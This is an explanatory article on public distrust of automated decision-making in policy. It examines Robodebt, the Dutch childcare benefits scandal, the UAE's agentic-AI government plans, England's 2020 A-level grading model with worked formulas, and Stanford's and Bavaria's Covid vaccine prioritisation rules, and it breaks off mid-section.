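# Public distrust of automated public health and climate policy, and the cases behind it

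## What automated policy is and how the cases are judged

Automated policy means letting a formula, statistical model or machine-learning system make or largely determine a public decision. Governments and hospitals have used such systems to share out vaccines, grade pupils, order people into quarantine, release disaster money and classify land by its exposure to climate risk. Many of these decisions drew little comment. Others led to protests, lawsuits and official inquiries, and a common complaint was that a machine had overridden human judgement.

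That charge can describe different events. A computer may have issued an order that no official ever looked at. An official may have seen the output, doubted it and followed it anyway. Or ministers may have chosen a harsh rule years earlier, which a computer then applied quickly and to everyone. Different people are responsible in each case, and a safeguard that would prevent one may not prevent another.

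Two welfare scandals did much to shape what the public now expects of automated policy, though neither involved health or climate. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly labelled thousands of parents as fraudsters and clawed back their childcare benefits. In Australia, under the Robodebt scheme, the government demanded that welfare recipients repay debts that many of them did not owe. Both are now standard examples of government by algorithm, but official inquiries placed much of the blame elsewhere.

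Robodebt began in 2015 and relied on income averaging. For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half with no earnings. Her yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the formula would assign her A$1,000 for every fortnight she was on benefits and produce a debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging, as the government used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the commission's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, attributed the failure to people who misjudged what the automated system could do.

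The Dutch case did involve machine learning. In 2013 the tax authority adopted a "risk classification model" with self-learning elements to single out applicants supposedly more likely to submit inaccurate information, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Yet the National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, told a parliamentary inquiry that the decisions to punish parents "were not automated decisions" and that "someone purposefully made that decision," according to NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023). The chronology supports him. A senior judge told the same inquiry that the courts had treated the benefits law as mandatory since 2006, seven years before the risk model, so even a minor irregularity could oblige parents to repay. The inquiry's report, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens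 en recht* (2024) ("blind to people and law"), blamed the cabinet, parliament, agencies and courts, and treated unsubstantiated risk scores as having made the harm worse.

Nobody has a reliable count of the Dutch victims. The state compensated 44,000 people, but NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reported on a newspaper investigation whose sources believed at least 20,000 of them had not been victims. The finance ministry said it could not tell without reassessing every file.

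### Four kinds of system

A hand-written scoring rule adds up points that people have assigned to factors such as age or working with infected patients. Anyone who has the rule and the inputs can check the result with pencil and paper. Stanford's hospital used such a formula to allocate its first Covid vaccines, and Robodebt's averaging was even simpler.

A statistical or simulation model estimates something that nobody has measured, or projects something that has not happened. In 2020, England estimated pupils' exam grades partly from their schools' past results. An epidemic simulation computes how an infection would spread if people met, fell ill and recovered at assumed rates. Experts write the equations and fit them to data, and they can usually say which assumption most affects a result.

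Machine learning software derives its rules from data instead of having people write them. Greece used it in 2020 to choose which arriving travellers to test for Covid. Such a system may find patterns that no expert would have thought of, and its owners may struggle to explain why it picked one person over another.

A language model is a form of machine learning, but it merits a separate category because it works on ordinary words. After training on very large amounts of text, it can read a request, summarise a file or draft a reply. British ministries have used one such tool, Redbox, to speed up ministerial work. An AI agent is a language model connected to other software so that it can carry out a series of steps, such as checking a record and then issuing a permit. The industry calls this approach "agentic AI".

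Much of what the public calls AI consists of scoring rules and statistical models. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun pointed out that even Robodebt "was not technically an AI system". The distinction matters most for complaints about secrecy. An agency that keeps a scoring rule secret has chosen to do so, since it could print the rule on one page, but an agency using machine learning can publish everything it has and still leave an applicant with no usable explanation.

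### Four degrees of control

The kind of system does not determine how much power it has. A crude points table can bind absolutely, and a sophisticated simulation can sit in an appendix that ministers ignore. Control comes in four degrees:

- The system advises and officials decide. Climate projections and Covid simulations have this role, and Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, argues that AI should complement policymakers' judgement in the same way.
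- The system sets a default that staff may change. Stanford's formula produced a vaccine allocation that the hospital's managers were free to amend.
- The output binds unless the affected person appeals. In 2020 Israel sent quarantine orders to people whose phones had been near an infected person's, and each order stood unless the recipient got it lifted.
- The output binds and nobody may override it. In Australia an assessor gathers facts about an older person, a tool converts them into a level of home-care support, and the assessor cannot alter the level, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported.

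In the Australian example, however, people can ask the department for an internal review, and the government expects to open a route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Absolute cases are rare, because someone could usually have stopped the output, though perhaps only by changing the law.

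Practice can also differ greatly from the formal arrangement. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, can turn advice into something close to an order. A clerk who may change a default will seldom do so with only three minutes per file and a duty to justify every change in writing. A right of appeal is little use to someone who cannot tell how the agency reached its figure. Even plain advice can affect outcomes. Pérez-Ortiz warns that a forecast can sway decision-makers and so help to bring about what it predicted.

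### Three questions for every case

One question in judging each case is who chose the objective, the quantity that designers build a system to maximise or minimise, such as infections found or damage avoided. Optimisation means choosing the option that scores best on that quantity. In public policy somebody picks the objective, whether or not they do so openly. Often they also pick a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they care about, such as age for the risk of severe illness. In the Dutch case, the inquiry found that agencies had worked with "business cases" in which money recovered from claimants helped to justify the effort. This incentive, which did not come from an algorithm, gave the agencies a reason to look for fraud even where there was none.

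One question for each case is who could overrule the output and whether they did. An override is a decision by an authorised person to set the output aside in a particular case. The fault lies in the design if nobody had this power, and at least partly in deference if somebody had it but did not use it. In the second situation, one also has to ask what made it easy to defer. Dutch judges, for example, could have intervened but were slow to do so. Judges in Rotterdam raised concerns about the strict reading of the benefits law in 2014, but the country's highest administrative court did not abandon that reading until 2019.

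The cases are judged partly by what the affected people could see and contest. Contestability is the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed, and it starts with knowing that an automated system was involved. Australia's information commissioner reviewed 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reported that four disclosed doing so, nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten said nothing. One agency declared that it used no AI without human oversight, but outside evidence showed that its online portal calculated fees automatically. Those could both be true, because officials may read "AI" narrowly, so the commissioner wants agencies to list every type of automated decision, including those made by simple calculators.

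### Legitimacy, and what "too cold" can mean

A decision has legitimacy when people, including those it disadvantages, accept that the decision-maker acted rightfully. Political scientists who study the European Union divide legitimacy into three parts, and *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020) applied this division to AI in government. Input legitimacy concerns who had a say, throughput legitimacy concerns whether the procedure was open, even-handed and accountable, and output legitimacy concerns what the decision achieved.

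A system can do well on one part and badly on the others. A vaccine formula might save more lives than any alternative and still anger nurses who learned of it only when their names were missing from the list. A points table might follow long consultation, with every weight published, and still send the doses to the wrong people. Arguments about automated policy often stay unresolved because defenders cite results and critics cite procedure, so neither side's evidence addresses the other's point.

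The complaint that a system is too cold also combines at least four objections, which need different fixes.

An automated system may pursue the wrong goal. Better data and kinder staff will not fix this, because they only serve the wrong goal more efficiently. Fixing it takes a political decision to change the goal. In other cases the goal may be sound but the data wrong, as when a yearly average stands in for what a person earned in a given fortnight. A sympathetic official who trusted the same figure would make the same mistake, so adding a human reviewer achieves little unless the reviewer can find out the true figure.

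A rule may also suit most people but fail in a particular case. Human discretion answers this objection best, but officials who are allowed to bend a rule for a deserving person may also bend it for a friend, or refuse to bend it for someone they dislike. Lastly, there may be no one answerable for the decision. When the person asks for an explanation, each office refers them to another office or attributes the decision to the software. This grievance can remain even when the decision was correct.

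Public statements rarely separate these complaints. In Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, Anne Ruston, the Australian opposition's health spokeswoman, said older people "should not be reduced to a score generated by a computer". She was objecting mainly to the lack of room for exceptions. She then attacked the claim that a qualified human was in control, which is a complaint about answerability.

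### A government half run by agents

The question has become more pressing because the United Arab Emirates now proposes to automate on a far larger scale. In April 2026 it announced that it would move half of its government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. The official statement, the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, described "autonomous execution and decision-making" and systems that run a series of actions without human intervention. It also said the government would assess ministers partly on how fast they adopted the change. In May the Cabinet approved a first list of services, a national policy on AI in health care, and the drafting of a federal health AI law covering liability and patients' rights, according to the Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*.

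Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, a former UNESCO official and a former Slovenian minister, called the plan reckless in an opinion article that April. They argued that a caseworker's mistake hurts one person, while an agent's can reach thousands before anyone notices. They also argued that a chain of automated steps hides where the error arose, and that citizens end up having to prove their innocence. They cite the Dutch scandal as proof but overstate the system's role. They write that a self-learning system wrongly accused some 35,000 families, which leaves out the ministers, officials and judges whom the parliamentary inquiry blamed. Their point about scale does not depend on the Dutch case, and Robodebt supports it well enough.

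The Emirati government has described further safeguards since the article was published. Under a design guide from August, customers should be able to object or make corrections, and exceptional cases should pass to an employee, according to the Khaleej Times' *UAE launches unified guide for designing government services powered by Agentic AI* (2026). The minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, said that every federal agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions for audit. In Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI 'control tower' as agents set to run government services*, he also said that about 30 per cent of services were beyond the government's tolerance for error, called decisions that affect a person's livelihood "a red line", and held the institution that deploys an agent responsible for any harm. In principle, these safeguards partly answer the complaint that no one is answerable. How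 they work for a person with a grievance is harder to judge, because most of the services that officials advertise are routine. For example, Abu Dhabi's platform automatically renews certain licences and medical appointments, according to WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026).

The Cabinet approved a full strategy on 25 November 2026. The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) reported that the strategy aims to cut the time government operations take by at least half, and that a government-wide assistant called Mira will open to the public in March 2027, with health care among its first subjects. The wording of the main target has changed slightly since April's statement, which promised autonomous decisions. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge*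 (2026) describes a transition to "models supported by Agentic AI" across half of operations, services and procedures. The November wording would cover both officials who decide with an agent's help and agents that decide alone.

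## England's exam-grade algorithm, 2020

In August 2020 a statistical model set most of the A-level grades in England. Pupils take A levels at about 18 and receive grades from A* down to E, which universities rely on to fill their places. The model used no machine learning, and anyone with the data could have repeated its calculations in a spreadsheet. It lowered nearly two in five of the grades that teachers had proposed, and ministers dropped it within days.

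### Why there were no exams

The government had contingency plans for a sick pupil, a flooded school or a leaked paper, but none for losing a whole exam season, according to *Corporate statement of Jenny Oldroyd on behalf of the Department for Education* (2025). Oldroyd, a director at the department, wrote it for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry.

On 16 March 2020 officials gave ministers three options: hold the exams as planned, delay them until September, or cancel them and award grades from teachers' judgements, adjusted for consistency between schools. Officials opposed a delay because months of learning at home could hurt poorer pupils most and late results would disrupt entry to universities and colleges. They advised ministers to keep planning for exams. Two days later the government closed schools to most children and cancelled the exams. The department has found no document showing exactly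 how ministers reached the exam decision, and can only place it within about three hours on 18 March.

On 31 March Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, sent formal instructions to Ofqual, England's exam regulator. Ofqual is independent of ministers but must have regard to policies that they direct it to consider. Williamson asked for grades based on schools' judgements of their pupils and adjusted to a common standard. He also wanted the distribution of grades to follow, as far as possible, a similar profile to earlier years. With this last requirement, Williamson largely fixed the model's objective. His department feared that a sudden jump in grades would devalue the 2020 results and be unfair to pupils from other years who competed with that year's group.

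### How the model worked

For each pupil in each subject, teachers supplied the grade they thought the pupil would most likely have got in the exam, and the pupil's rank among everyone at the school taking that subject. Ofqual wanted the ranking because research suggests that people compare pupils with one another more accurately than they predict grades.

The exam boards then predicted how many pupils at each school should get each grade. Ofqual published the method on results day in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). Without the subscripts for school and grade, the formula is:

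P = c + r × (q − p)

All the symbols except r stand for the share of pupils at a school who reach a given grade or better in one subject.

- c is the share who actually reached it in the previous three years.
- p is the share of those past pupils who would have reached it if they had done as well as pupils across the country with similar GCSE results. GCSEs are the exams that pupils take at 16.
- q is the same national estimate for the 2020 pupils.
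- r is the proportion of pupils whose GCSE results the boards could find, using the past or the present figure, whichever is lower.
- P is the predicted share for 2020.

The formula started with a school's past results and adjusted them up or down if the new year group had done better or worse at GCSE than earlier ones. In Ofqual's illustration, 42.7 per cent of a school's past pupils had got a B or better. Based on GCSE results and national patterns, 38.3 per cent of those pupils would have been expected to do so, compared with 43.7 per cent of the 2020 group. The exam boards could match 89 per cent of pupils to their GCSE results, so the formula applied 89 per cent of the difference. The prediction rose to 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3), or 47.5 per cent.

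The boards then used the teachers' ranking to assign grades in the predicted shares. In the illustrative school of 35 pupils, those ranked 1 to 17 got a B or better. The pupil ranked last got a U (ungraded) because a few earlier pupils at the school had failed. Finally, the boards gave pupils notional marks according to their positions and shifted the grade boundaries nationally so that each subject's results fitted a national prediction. Pupils closest to a boundary were the first to change grade.

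The formula did not include the grade the teacher had proposed. In a large class, teachers ranked the pupils, and the school's past results determined how many of each grade were available.

Statistics also influence grades in an ordinary year. Ofqual's witness statement to the inquiry said that exam boards use earlier results to predict how a national year group will perform, and that these predictions help them set grade boundaries. Roughly the same proportion of pupils gets each grade from one year to the next. But an exceptional pupil at a weak school can still earn a high grade by doing well in the exam. In 2020 the boards applied similar reasoning to each school separately, and they had no exam papers with which to correct the predictions.

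### The best pupil in a class of twenty

Suppose 60 pupils at a school took a subject in the three years before 2020. Three got an A and none got an A*. All had middling GCSE results, and nationally about 0.5 per cent of such pupils get an A* in this subject. In 2020 the class has 20 pupils. Nineteen also have middling GCSE results, but the twentieth, Amina, was in the top tenth of the country at GCSE. In Ofqual's illustrative national table, 36.1 per cent of pupils like her got an A*.

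The school's past share of A* grades, c, is zero, and p is 0.5 per cent. For the new class, q is the average of nineteen chances of 0.5 per cent and one of 36.1 per cent, or about 2.3 per cent. If the boards can match every pupil, r is 1, and P is 0 + 1 × (2.3 − 0.5), or 1.8 per cent.

In a class of 20, the predicted share of A*s comes to about a third of a pupil. The boards had to match the prediction as closely as whole pupils allowed. A single A* would be 5 per cent of the class, which is further from the prediction than zero, so they award none. The same calculation for grade A allows two pupils, and Amina is one of them. Only the national adjustment at the end could still raise her grade.

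Based on her GCSE results alone, an A was her most likely grade. Her teacher, who had read her work for two years, might have had far better evidence that she was heading for an A*, but the formula did not use that evidence, and the teacher could only rank her first.

Ofqual treated small classes differently because a few past results say little about the next pupil. It measured size with a harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the smaller of two numbers. If n is the number of pupils in 2020 and N the number over the past years, the measure is:

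H = 1 ÷ (0.5/n + 0.5/N)

If H was below 5, the teachers' grades stood. If it was above 15, the model alone decided how many pupils got each grade. Between 5 and 15, the boards blended the teachers' grades with the model's prediction, giving the model more weight as H rose. At a school with steady numbers, the teachers' grades stopped counting at ten pupils a year. Amina's class has an H of 30. If her school had entered three pupils a year, H would have been 4.5 and her teacher's A* would have stood.

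Ofqual considered always giving teachers' grades some weight, but rejected the idea because results for even fairly large classes would then have moved noticeably away from the statistical prediction. The change might not have helped Amina. The formula Ofqual examined would have given her teacher's grades a weight of one sixth. If the teacher had proposed a single A*, the predicted share of A*s would have risen to 2.3 per cent, just short of the 2.5 per cent needed to round up to one A*.

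### What pupils received

Ofqual reported that exam boards lowered 39.1 per cent of the 718,276 A-level grades that teachers had proposed in England. Most of these fell by one grade, but 3.5 per cent of the total fell by two or more. The boards raised 2.2 per cent and left the rest unchanged. Overall results still went up, with 27.6 per cent of grades at A or A*, compared with 25.2 per cent in 2019.

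The increase varied by type of school. The table shows the percentage of grades at A or A*, leaving out a mixed group of other institutions.

| Type of school or college | 2019 | 2020 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (fee-paying) | 43.9 | 48.6 | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8 | 21.8 | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6 | 25.3 | +1.7 |
| Selective state school | 36.0 | 37.2 | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form or further education college | 20.5 | 20.8 | +0.3 |

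Ofqual said these differences were similar to those of a typical year, but in 2019 results had fallen by between 1.1 and 1.9 points at all five types of school, so the gaps between them had hardly changed. The most likely reason for the difference in 2020 is the rule for small classes, since private schools tend to teach in smaller groups than sixth-form colleges do. The results by subject fit this explanation. The share of grades at A or A* rose by 16.5 points in music, where 69 per cent of schools had very small entries, and by half a point in psychology, where 8 per cent did.

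Ofqual had expected small classes to gain. In simulations that assumed teachers would be generous with 30 per cent of pupils, the small-class rule raised the share of A and A* grades by about 0.9 percentage points. Ofqual chose not to offset this by marking down larger classes, because those pupils would have received worse grades than their own predictions justified. The decision was defensible, but it still left pupils in large classes at a disadvantage to those in small ones.

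After protests from pupils, parents and schools, the government changed its policy. Pupils kept the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records.

### Were the teachers' grades too high?

Ofqual's main defence was that teachers had been too generous, some much more than others. Almost all the teachers it interviewed said they had predicted how a pupil would do on a good day. Each prediction might be reasonable on its own, but some pupils have a bad day in a real exam season, so grades that assume nobody does will be too high overall.

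After the reversal, no pupil received a grade below the teacher's, so the teachers' grades set a minimum for the final results. At least 37.7 per cent of A-level grades were an A or A*, a rise of at least 12.5 percentage points in one year. Between 2018 and 2019 the figure had changed by about one point. The share of A* grades rose from 7.7 per cent to at least 13.9 per cent. Pupils are unlikely to have improved that much, especially after months out of school.

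The evidence that schools graded unevenly is also strong, though it comes from the department and its regulator. Oldroyd quoted a July 2020 analysis that found some schools with a normal spread of past grades had submitted nothing below an A. The reversal rewarded those schools. Pupils whose teachers had followed the instructions strictly now competed for university places with pupils whose teachers had not. Two equally able pupils could still get different grades, now because one school was more generous, where under the model it had been because of who had attended their schools before them.

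Ofqual tested the model on 2019 data, excluding schools with fewer than ten entrants, and found that in 51 of 55 A-level subjects it placed more than 90 per cent of pupils within one grade of their actual result. It also found that the model predicted the exact grade about as often as an ordinary examiner's marking agrees with a senior examiner's. These findings do not prove that the model marked down the right pupils.

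Both results assumed that teachers had ranked their pupils correctly, which nobody could check. A margin of one grade is also wide for a pupil whose university offer requires an A. The comparison with marking also leaves out which pupils the errors affect. Poor marking can affect any pupil, and pupils can ask for a review of it, but the model was most likely to be wrong about pupils who differed most from earlier pupils at their school. In Ofqual's tests on GCSE English language, schools' actual results changed more from year to year than the model predicted, so a school that had improved quickly could also lose out.

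Many critics also said that the model punished poor pupils. The evidence for this is mixed. In Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020), the overall adjustments were similar across social groups. They lowered results more for better-off pupils at A and A*, and more for poorer pupils at lower grades. Even if a model leaves the average gap between rich and poor pupils unchanged, it can still deny a top grade to the best pupil at a school where no one has earned one before.

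### Appeals and warnings

Williamson's instructions also kept appeals narrow. Schools could ask, on a pupil's behalf, whether the boards had used the right data and followed the process correctly, but they could not appeal on the grounds that the pupil deserved a better grade. A pupil who disagreed with a correctly calculated grade could sit an exam in the autumn, too late for a university course starting that September. The output was in effect binding, since nobody had the power to override it for one pupil, and ministers could only keep the model or abandon it for everyone.

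The advice of 16 March warned that adjusting teachers' grades "may lead to a high level of challenge". Oldroyd wrote that officials and ministers recognised from the start that the process could never be completely fair to everyone. At that stage they worried more that teachers' predictions would disadvantage poorer pupils and some ethnic minorities, and they saw the adjustment partly as protection against bias. On 21 July Ofqual said publicly that schools had submitted higher grades than it expected, so many would have to come down.

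Scotland then issued its results and faced a similar revolt. Files released by the Department for Education (2021) show that Labour's education spokeswoman, Kate Green, wrote to Williamson on 5 August seeking urgent assurances for worried pupils, and that Ofqual and the department were exchanging emails about her letter that evening. England still published its results on 13 August.

Helen MacNamara, then deputy cabinet secretary, told the inquiry that the department had known in July that grades would be unfair to some pupils, and that she "could not believe" England had repeated Scotland's problem a week later, according to EdCentral. Simon Case, then the top civil servant in the prime minister's office, called the reversal "the most awful governing I think I've ever seen" in messages at the time, Schools Week reported. He told the inquiry that some officials had asked questions beforehand.

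These are the recollections and private messages of people outside the education department, not findings by the inquiry. MacNamara was more cautious at the time. In *Exam results 2020*, a note of 24 August 2020 that the inquiry released in October 2025, she wrote that the episode had damaged public confidence in the department and Ofqual but that it was too early for firm conclusions. She left open whether the government should hold its own review.

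Ministers had asked for stable grades across the country, and Ofqual's algorithm mostly did what it was designed to do. It kept national results fairly close to those of 2019, and Ofqual twice described the pattern of results as a sign that the method was operating as intended. But without exams, Ofqual had to overrule teachers' grades for a large number of pupils, and it had no exam papers to show them as justification. Boris Johnson, prime minister in 2020, later told the inquiry that the algorithm did not work, the BBC reported.

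### The statistics regulator's review

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland used different models, and all three also reverted to schools' grades, so a technical fault specific to Ofqual's model is unlikely to have caused the revolt. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, examined all four models in *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021). It concluded that the teams had acted with integrity and that public confidence in any model would have been hard to win in the circumstances. It also thought that the exam regulators had placed too little emphasis on the models' limitations. They had relied on the models to predict a single grade for each pupil in each subject while also keeping national standards steady and disadvantaging no group.

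The Office for Statistics Regulation found that some of the failures came well before results day. The exam regulators had consulted education experts but had not asked a wide range of statisticians to examine their methods. They published the full details only with the results, partly because they were short of time and partly because they feared upsetting pupils or influencing the grades that schools submitted. They checked the results mostly in aggregate and reviewed few individual cases, expecting appeals to catch the errors. The Office said that the regulators could have predicted that the press would focus on pupils whose grades fell far below their teachers' predictions, and should have looked for such cases in advance.

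Public consultation had not revealed the danger either. According to Oldroyd, 89 per cent of respondents to Ofqual's consultation that spring supported the aims of statistical standardisation, though among teachers' unions and representative groups 45 per cent did. But people can support a common standard for all schools before they know that their own child will lose a university place because of it. The Office for Statistics Regulation found that where the exam regulators tested acceptability, they asked mainly about the process rather than its effect on individuals.

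*Securing public confidence in algorithms* sets out 40 lessons for people who build models and others for the ministers who commission them. Ministers should understand a model's assumptions, consider whether they need a model at all, and ask whether the public would accept its results even if they were right. A government that applied this last test strictly might give up a fair rule whenever the losers were angry enough. In 2020, though, applying it would have required someone to look at the pupils who stood to lose most and decide beforehand what to tell them.

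The Office for Statistics Regulation also feared that public bodies would now avoid useful models to escape a backlash. The government had already shown signs of this in January 2021. After it cancelled exams for a second year, Williamson promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms".

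## Vaccine queues at Stanford and in Bavaria

Four months after ministers dropped Ofqual's grading model in England, managers at Stanford's hospital in California blamed another algorithm for leaving nearly all their junior doctors out of the first Covid vaccinations. Early in 2021, the German state of Bavaria's booking system put 80-year-olds at the back of the queue. Both places used hand-written scoring rules far simpler than Ofqual's model. Anyone could have found the fault in either rule by running it on the waiting list and checking who came last.

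### How Stanford scored its staff

Stanford planned its first round in December 2020 around 5,000 doses of the Pfizer vaccine. It gave each employee a score between 0 and 3.48, and those with the highest scores were to go first, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020). MIT Technology Review obtained a slide describing the formula. BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) and Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line* took these inputs from it:

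- the employee's age, with points for people of about 65 and over or 25 and under
- how common Covid was among staff in the same job and department
- the share of Covid tests in that job and department that came back positive
- the share of all Stanford's Covid tests that came from people in that job
- guidance from California's Department of Public Health.

The first round of vaccinations included seven of the roughly 1,300 residents and fellows at Stanford, doctors who have finished medical school and are still training in a hospital.

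Residents missed out on the points for age, which went to the youngest and oldest staff, because few people finish medical school by 25 and hardly anyone is still a resident at 65. They also had no assigned "location" to enter into the calculation, according to a chief resident's email reported in Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents*. This is probably because residents rotate between units.

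The inputs also did not directly record how much time a person spent with Covid patients. The infection figures were a poor proxy for this, because good masks and careful procedures could keep infections low on a Covid ward, and its staff would then score as if their work were safe. The share of tests was also flawed, because a job that many people hold will produce many tests even if each person's risk is small.

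An invented example, with made-up weights much simpler than Stanford's, shows how these problems combine. Helen is a 68-year-old lung specialist who has seen her patients by video since March. Daniel is a 29-year-old resident who moves between the emergency department and intensive care.

| Points for | Helen | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Age divided by 100 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Being 65 or over, or 25 or under | 0.50 | 0 |
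| Infections in the department | 0.40 | 0 (no location) |
| Infections in the job | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **Total** | **1.88** | **0.59** |

Suppose a manager notices the gap and enters the emergency department as Daniel's location, which is worth a full point. His score rises to 1.59, which is still lower than Helen's. He overtakes her only if the manager also removes the 0.40 she gets for a department she no longer visits, which lowers her score to 1.48.

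Adding the points together was itself a weakness. The risk that someone dies of an infection caught at work is the chance of catching it there multiplied by the chance of dying from it. If Helen has no chance of catching Covid at work, that risk is zero at any age, but her age still counts in full when the points are added. Whitney Robinson, an epidemiologist at the University of North Carolina, made the related objection, in a tweet quoted by Government Technology, that health workers had come first in the queue because of their exposure, and Stanford had then ranked them by age.

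It was still reasonable for Stanford to consider age, since Covid killed far more old people than young ones. Experts interviewed in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (Ross and Brodwin, 2020) thought the formula was meant more to prevent deaths than infections. With that aim, an older doctor with even modest exposure might rightly come before a resident in her twenties. Part of the argument for vaccinating residents early is that an infected resident can pass the virus to patients and leaves a ward short of a doctor.

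Niraj Sehgal, the hospital's chief medical officer, told The Stanford Daily that other hospitals used similar variables and that any choice of weights would rank some group lower. He was right about the weights, but the list also gave places to senior staff working from home while doctors on Covid wards waited, which did little for either aim.

### A list that managers could have changed

On Thursday 17 December the chief residents wrote to Stanford's leaders that they understood the hospital had identified the error on Tuesday and had decided to release the list unrevised (Wamsley, *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents*). The hospital had planned a photo session on Friday to celebrate its first vaccinations. Instead, more than 200 residents and fellows protested, by The Stanford Daily's count. Tim Morrison, who directed the ambulatory care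 team, told protesters that the algorithm "clearly didn't work".

The hospital apologised the same day and took "complete responsibility" for the errors, according to Palo Alto Online (2020). It later set up a Vaccine Governance Committee to oversee a revised plan.

Senior doctors gave The Stanford Daily two explanations. Mary Leonard, who chaired the pediatrics department, had written to colleagues that most residents and fellows fell within the first 10,000 doses. Leaders had not realised that almost none would fall within the first 5,000. Sehgal said the lists were meant for review but came out early, and staff took them as final. He said the hospital began correcting this on Thursday morning, and he declined to say whether leaders had known of an error in the algorithm beforehand.

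The residents took no part in the decision, and their letter gave only their understanding of what happened on Tuesday. Their claim that leaders knowingly kept a faulty list is therefore unproven, though Sehgal did not deny it. His own account is not much more flattering, since it means the hospital released the list before anyone had finished checking it.

Whichever account is right, managers could add or remove any name, so the algorithm did not override them. Mary Hawn, who chaired the surgery department, called herself "disturbed and puzzled" by the list. According to Route Fifty, she emailed everyone in her department with a first-round place, asking them to bring along a resident who saw patients and let that person have the dose. The hospital changed course on the evening of the protest.

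Ziad Obermeyer, a physician and health policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, examined the formula for the article that Government Technology carried. He thought it gave too much weight to the risk of serious illness and too little to the risk of catching the virus. He also objected to the hospital's first excuse, saying that no one should "hide behind 'an error in the algorithm'" after designing the algorithm themselves. In 2019 he and his colleagues had reported a similar failure in a hospital algorithm that used patients' health spending as a proxy for how sick they were. Because Black patients tended to spend less, the algorithm rated them healthier than equally sick white patients.

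The people most likely to notice that residents were missing from the list had no part in drawing it up. Karen Hao, who had reported the story for MIT Technology Review, said in Marketplace's *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021) that no residents took part in the decision and that staff had no channel for feedback once the list was out. Angela Primbas, a resident, told The Stanford Daily that the hospital had also left senior doctors, the heads of training programmes and department chairs out of the decision.

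### What other hospitals did

The University of California, San Francisco brought together doctors, administrators and specialists in ethics and equity, who gave first priority for the vaccine to people working in Covid units and emergency rooms, whatever their job. They also considered staff from neighbourhoods with high infection rates, many of whom cleaned or did other work in the same high-risk places. A surgical fellow who got one of the first appointments said she had been picked by lottery, a method ethicists have also proposed for scarce treatments.

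Just over half of the first 896 UCSF employees to get the vaccine were nurses and residents. Senior doctors from emergency and intensive care made up 17.5 per cent. Drivers, cleaners and other workers made up about 8 per cent, including a housekeeper who was second in line.

Kaiser Permanente, which runs 21 medical centres in the region, also put staff with the most patient contact first. Stephen Parodi, who led its Covid response, said that Kaiser had never considered an algorithm and could not delegate the decision to anyone but its experts. He was still waiting for his own dose because he did not work in intensive care.

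UCSF's method was also a formula, a simple one that sorted employees by where they worked and then shuffled each group. It left even less to judgement in individual cases than Stanford's list did, so the comparison does not show that human judgement is better than formulas. Its advantage was that it used the most important fact and did not try to rank people whom the committee thought equally deserving. Many of the hospitals that Hao contacted also had simpler rules than Stanford's, usually based only on an employee's department.

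The evidence in favour of UCSF and Kaiser comes largely from their own senior doctors. One UCSF nurse on a Covid unit complained that the process was too slow, though she changed her mind when her turn came.

Stanford first replaced its formula with a first-come, first-served queue, giving out doses on Friday evening until they ran out. Andrea Henkel, a resident who had joined the protest, described "a free-for-all" and waited 90 minutes for her injection. Such a queue favours people who can leave their work for that long, which is often impossible for a doctor in the middle of an intensive care shift.

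The hospital soon changed the method again, emailing department heads to ask who was at highest risk. The new plan sorted workplaces into three levels of exposure, with emergency, intensive care and Covid units at the top, and still considered age and existing illnesses. According to Leonard, division chiefs and other leaders decided that senior doctors on the original list would have to wait until all the frontline residents and fellows had received a dose. By Monday night, more than 600 residents and fellows had received one. Department heads could have favoured their friends, but they knew who was working on the wards, which the formula had never measured.

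### Random ages in Bavaria

Bavaria's queue was much longer. By late March 2021 more than three million people had registered with BayIMCO, the state's central booking system. The highest priority group combined people aged 80 and over with younger people such as medical and care staff. Germany's vaccination commission had not ranked people within the group, so the state had to devise its own order.

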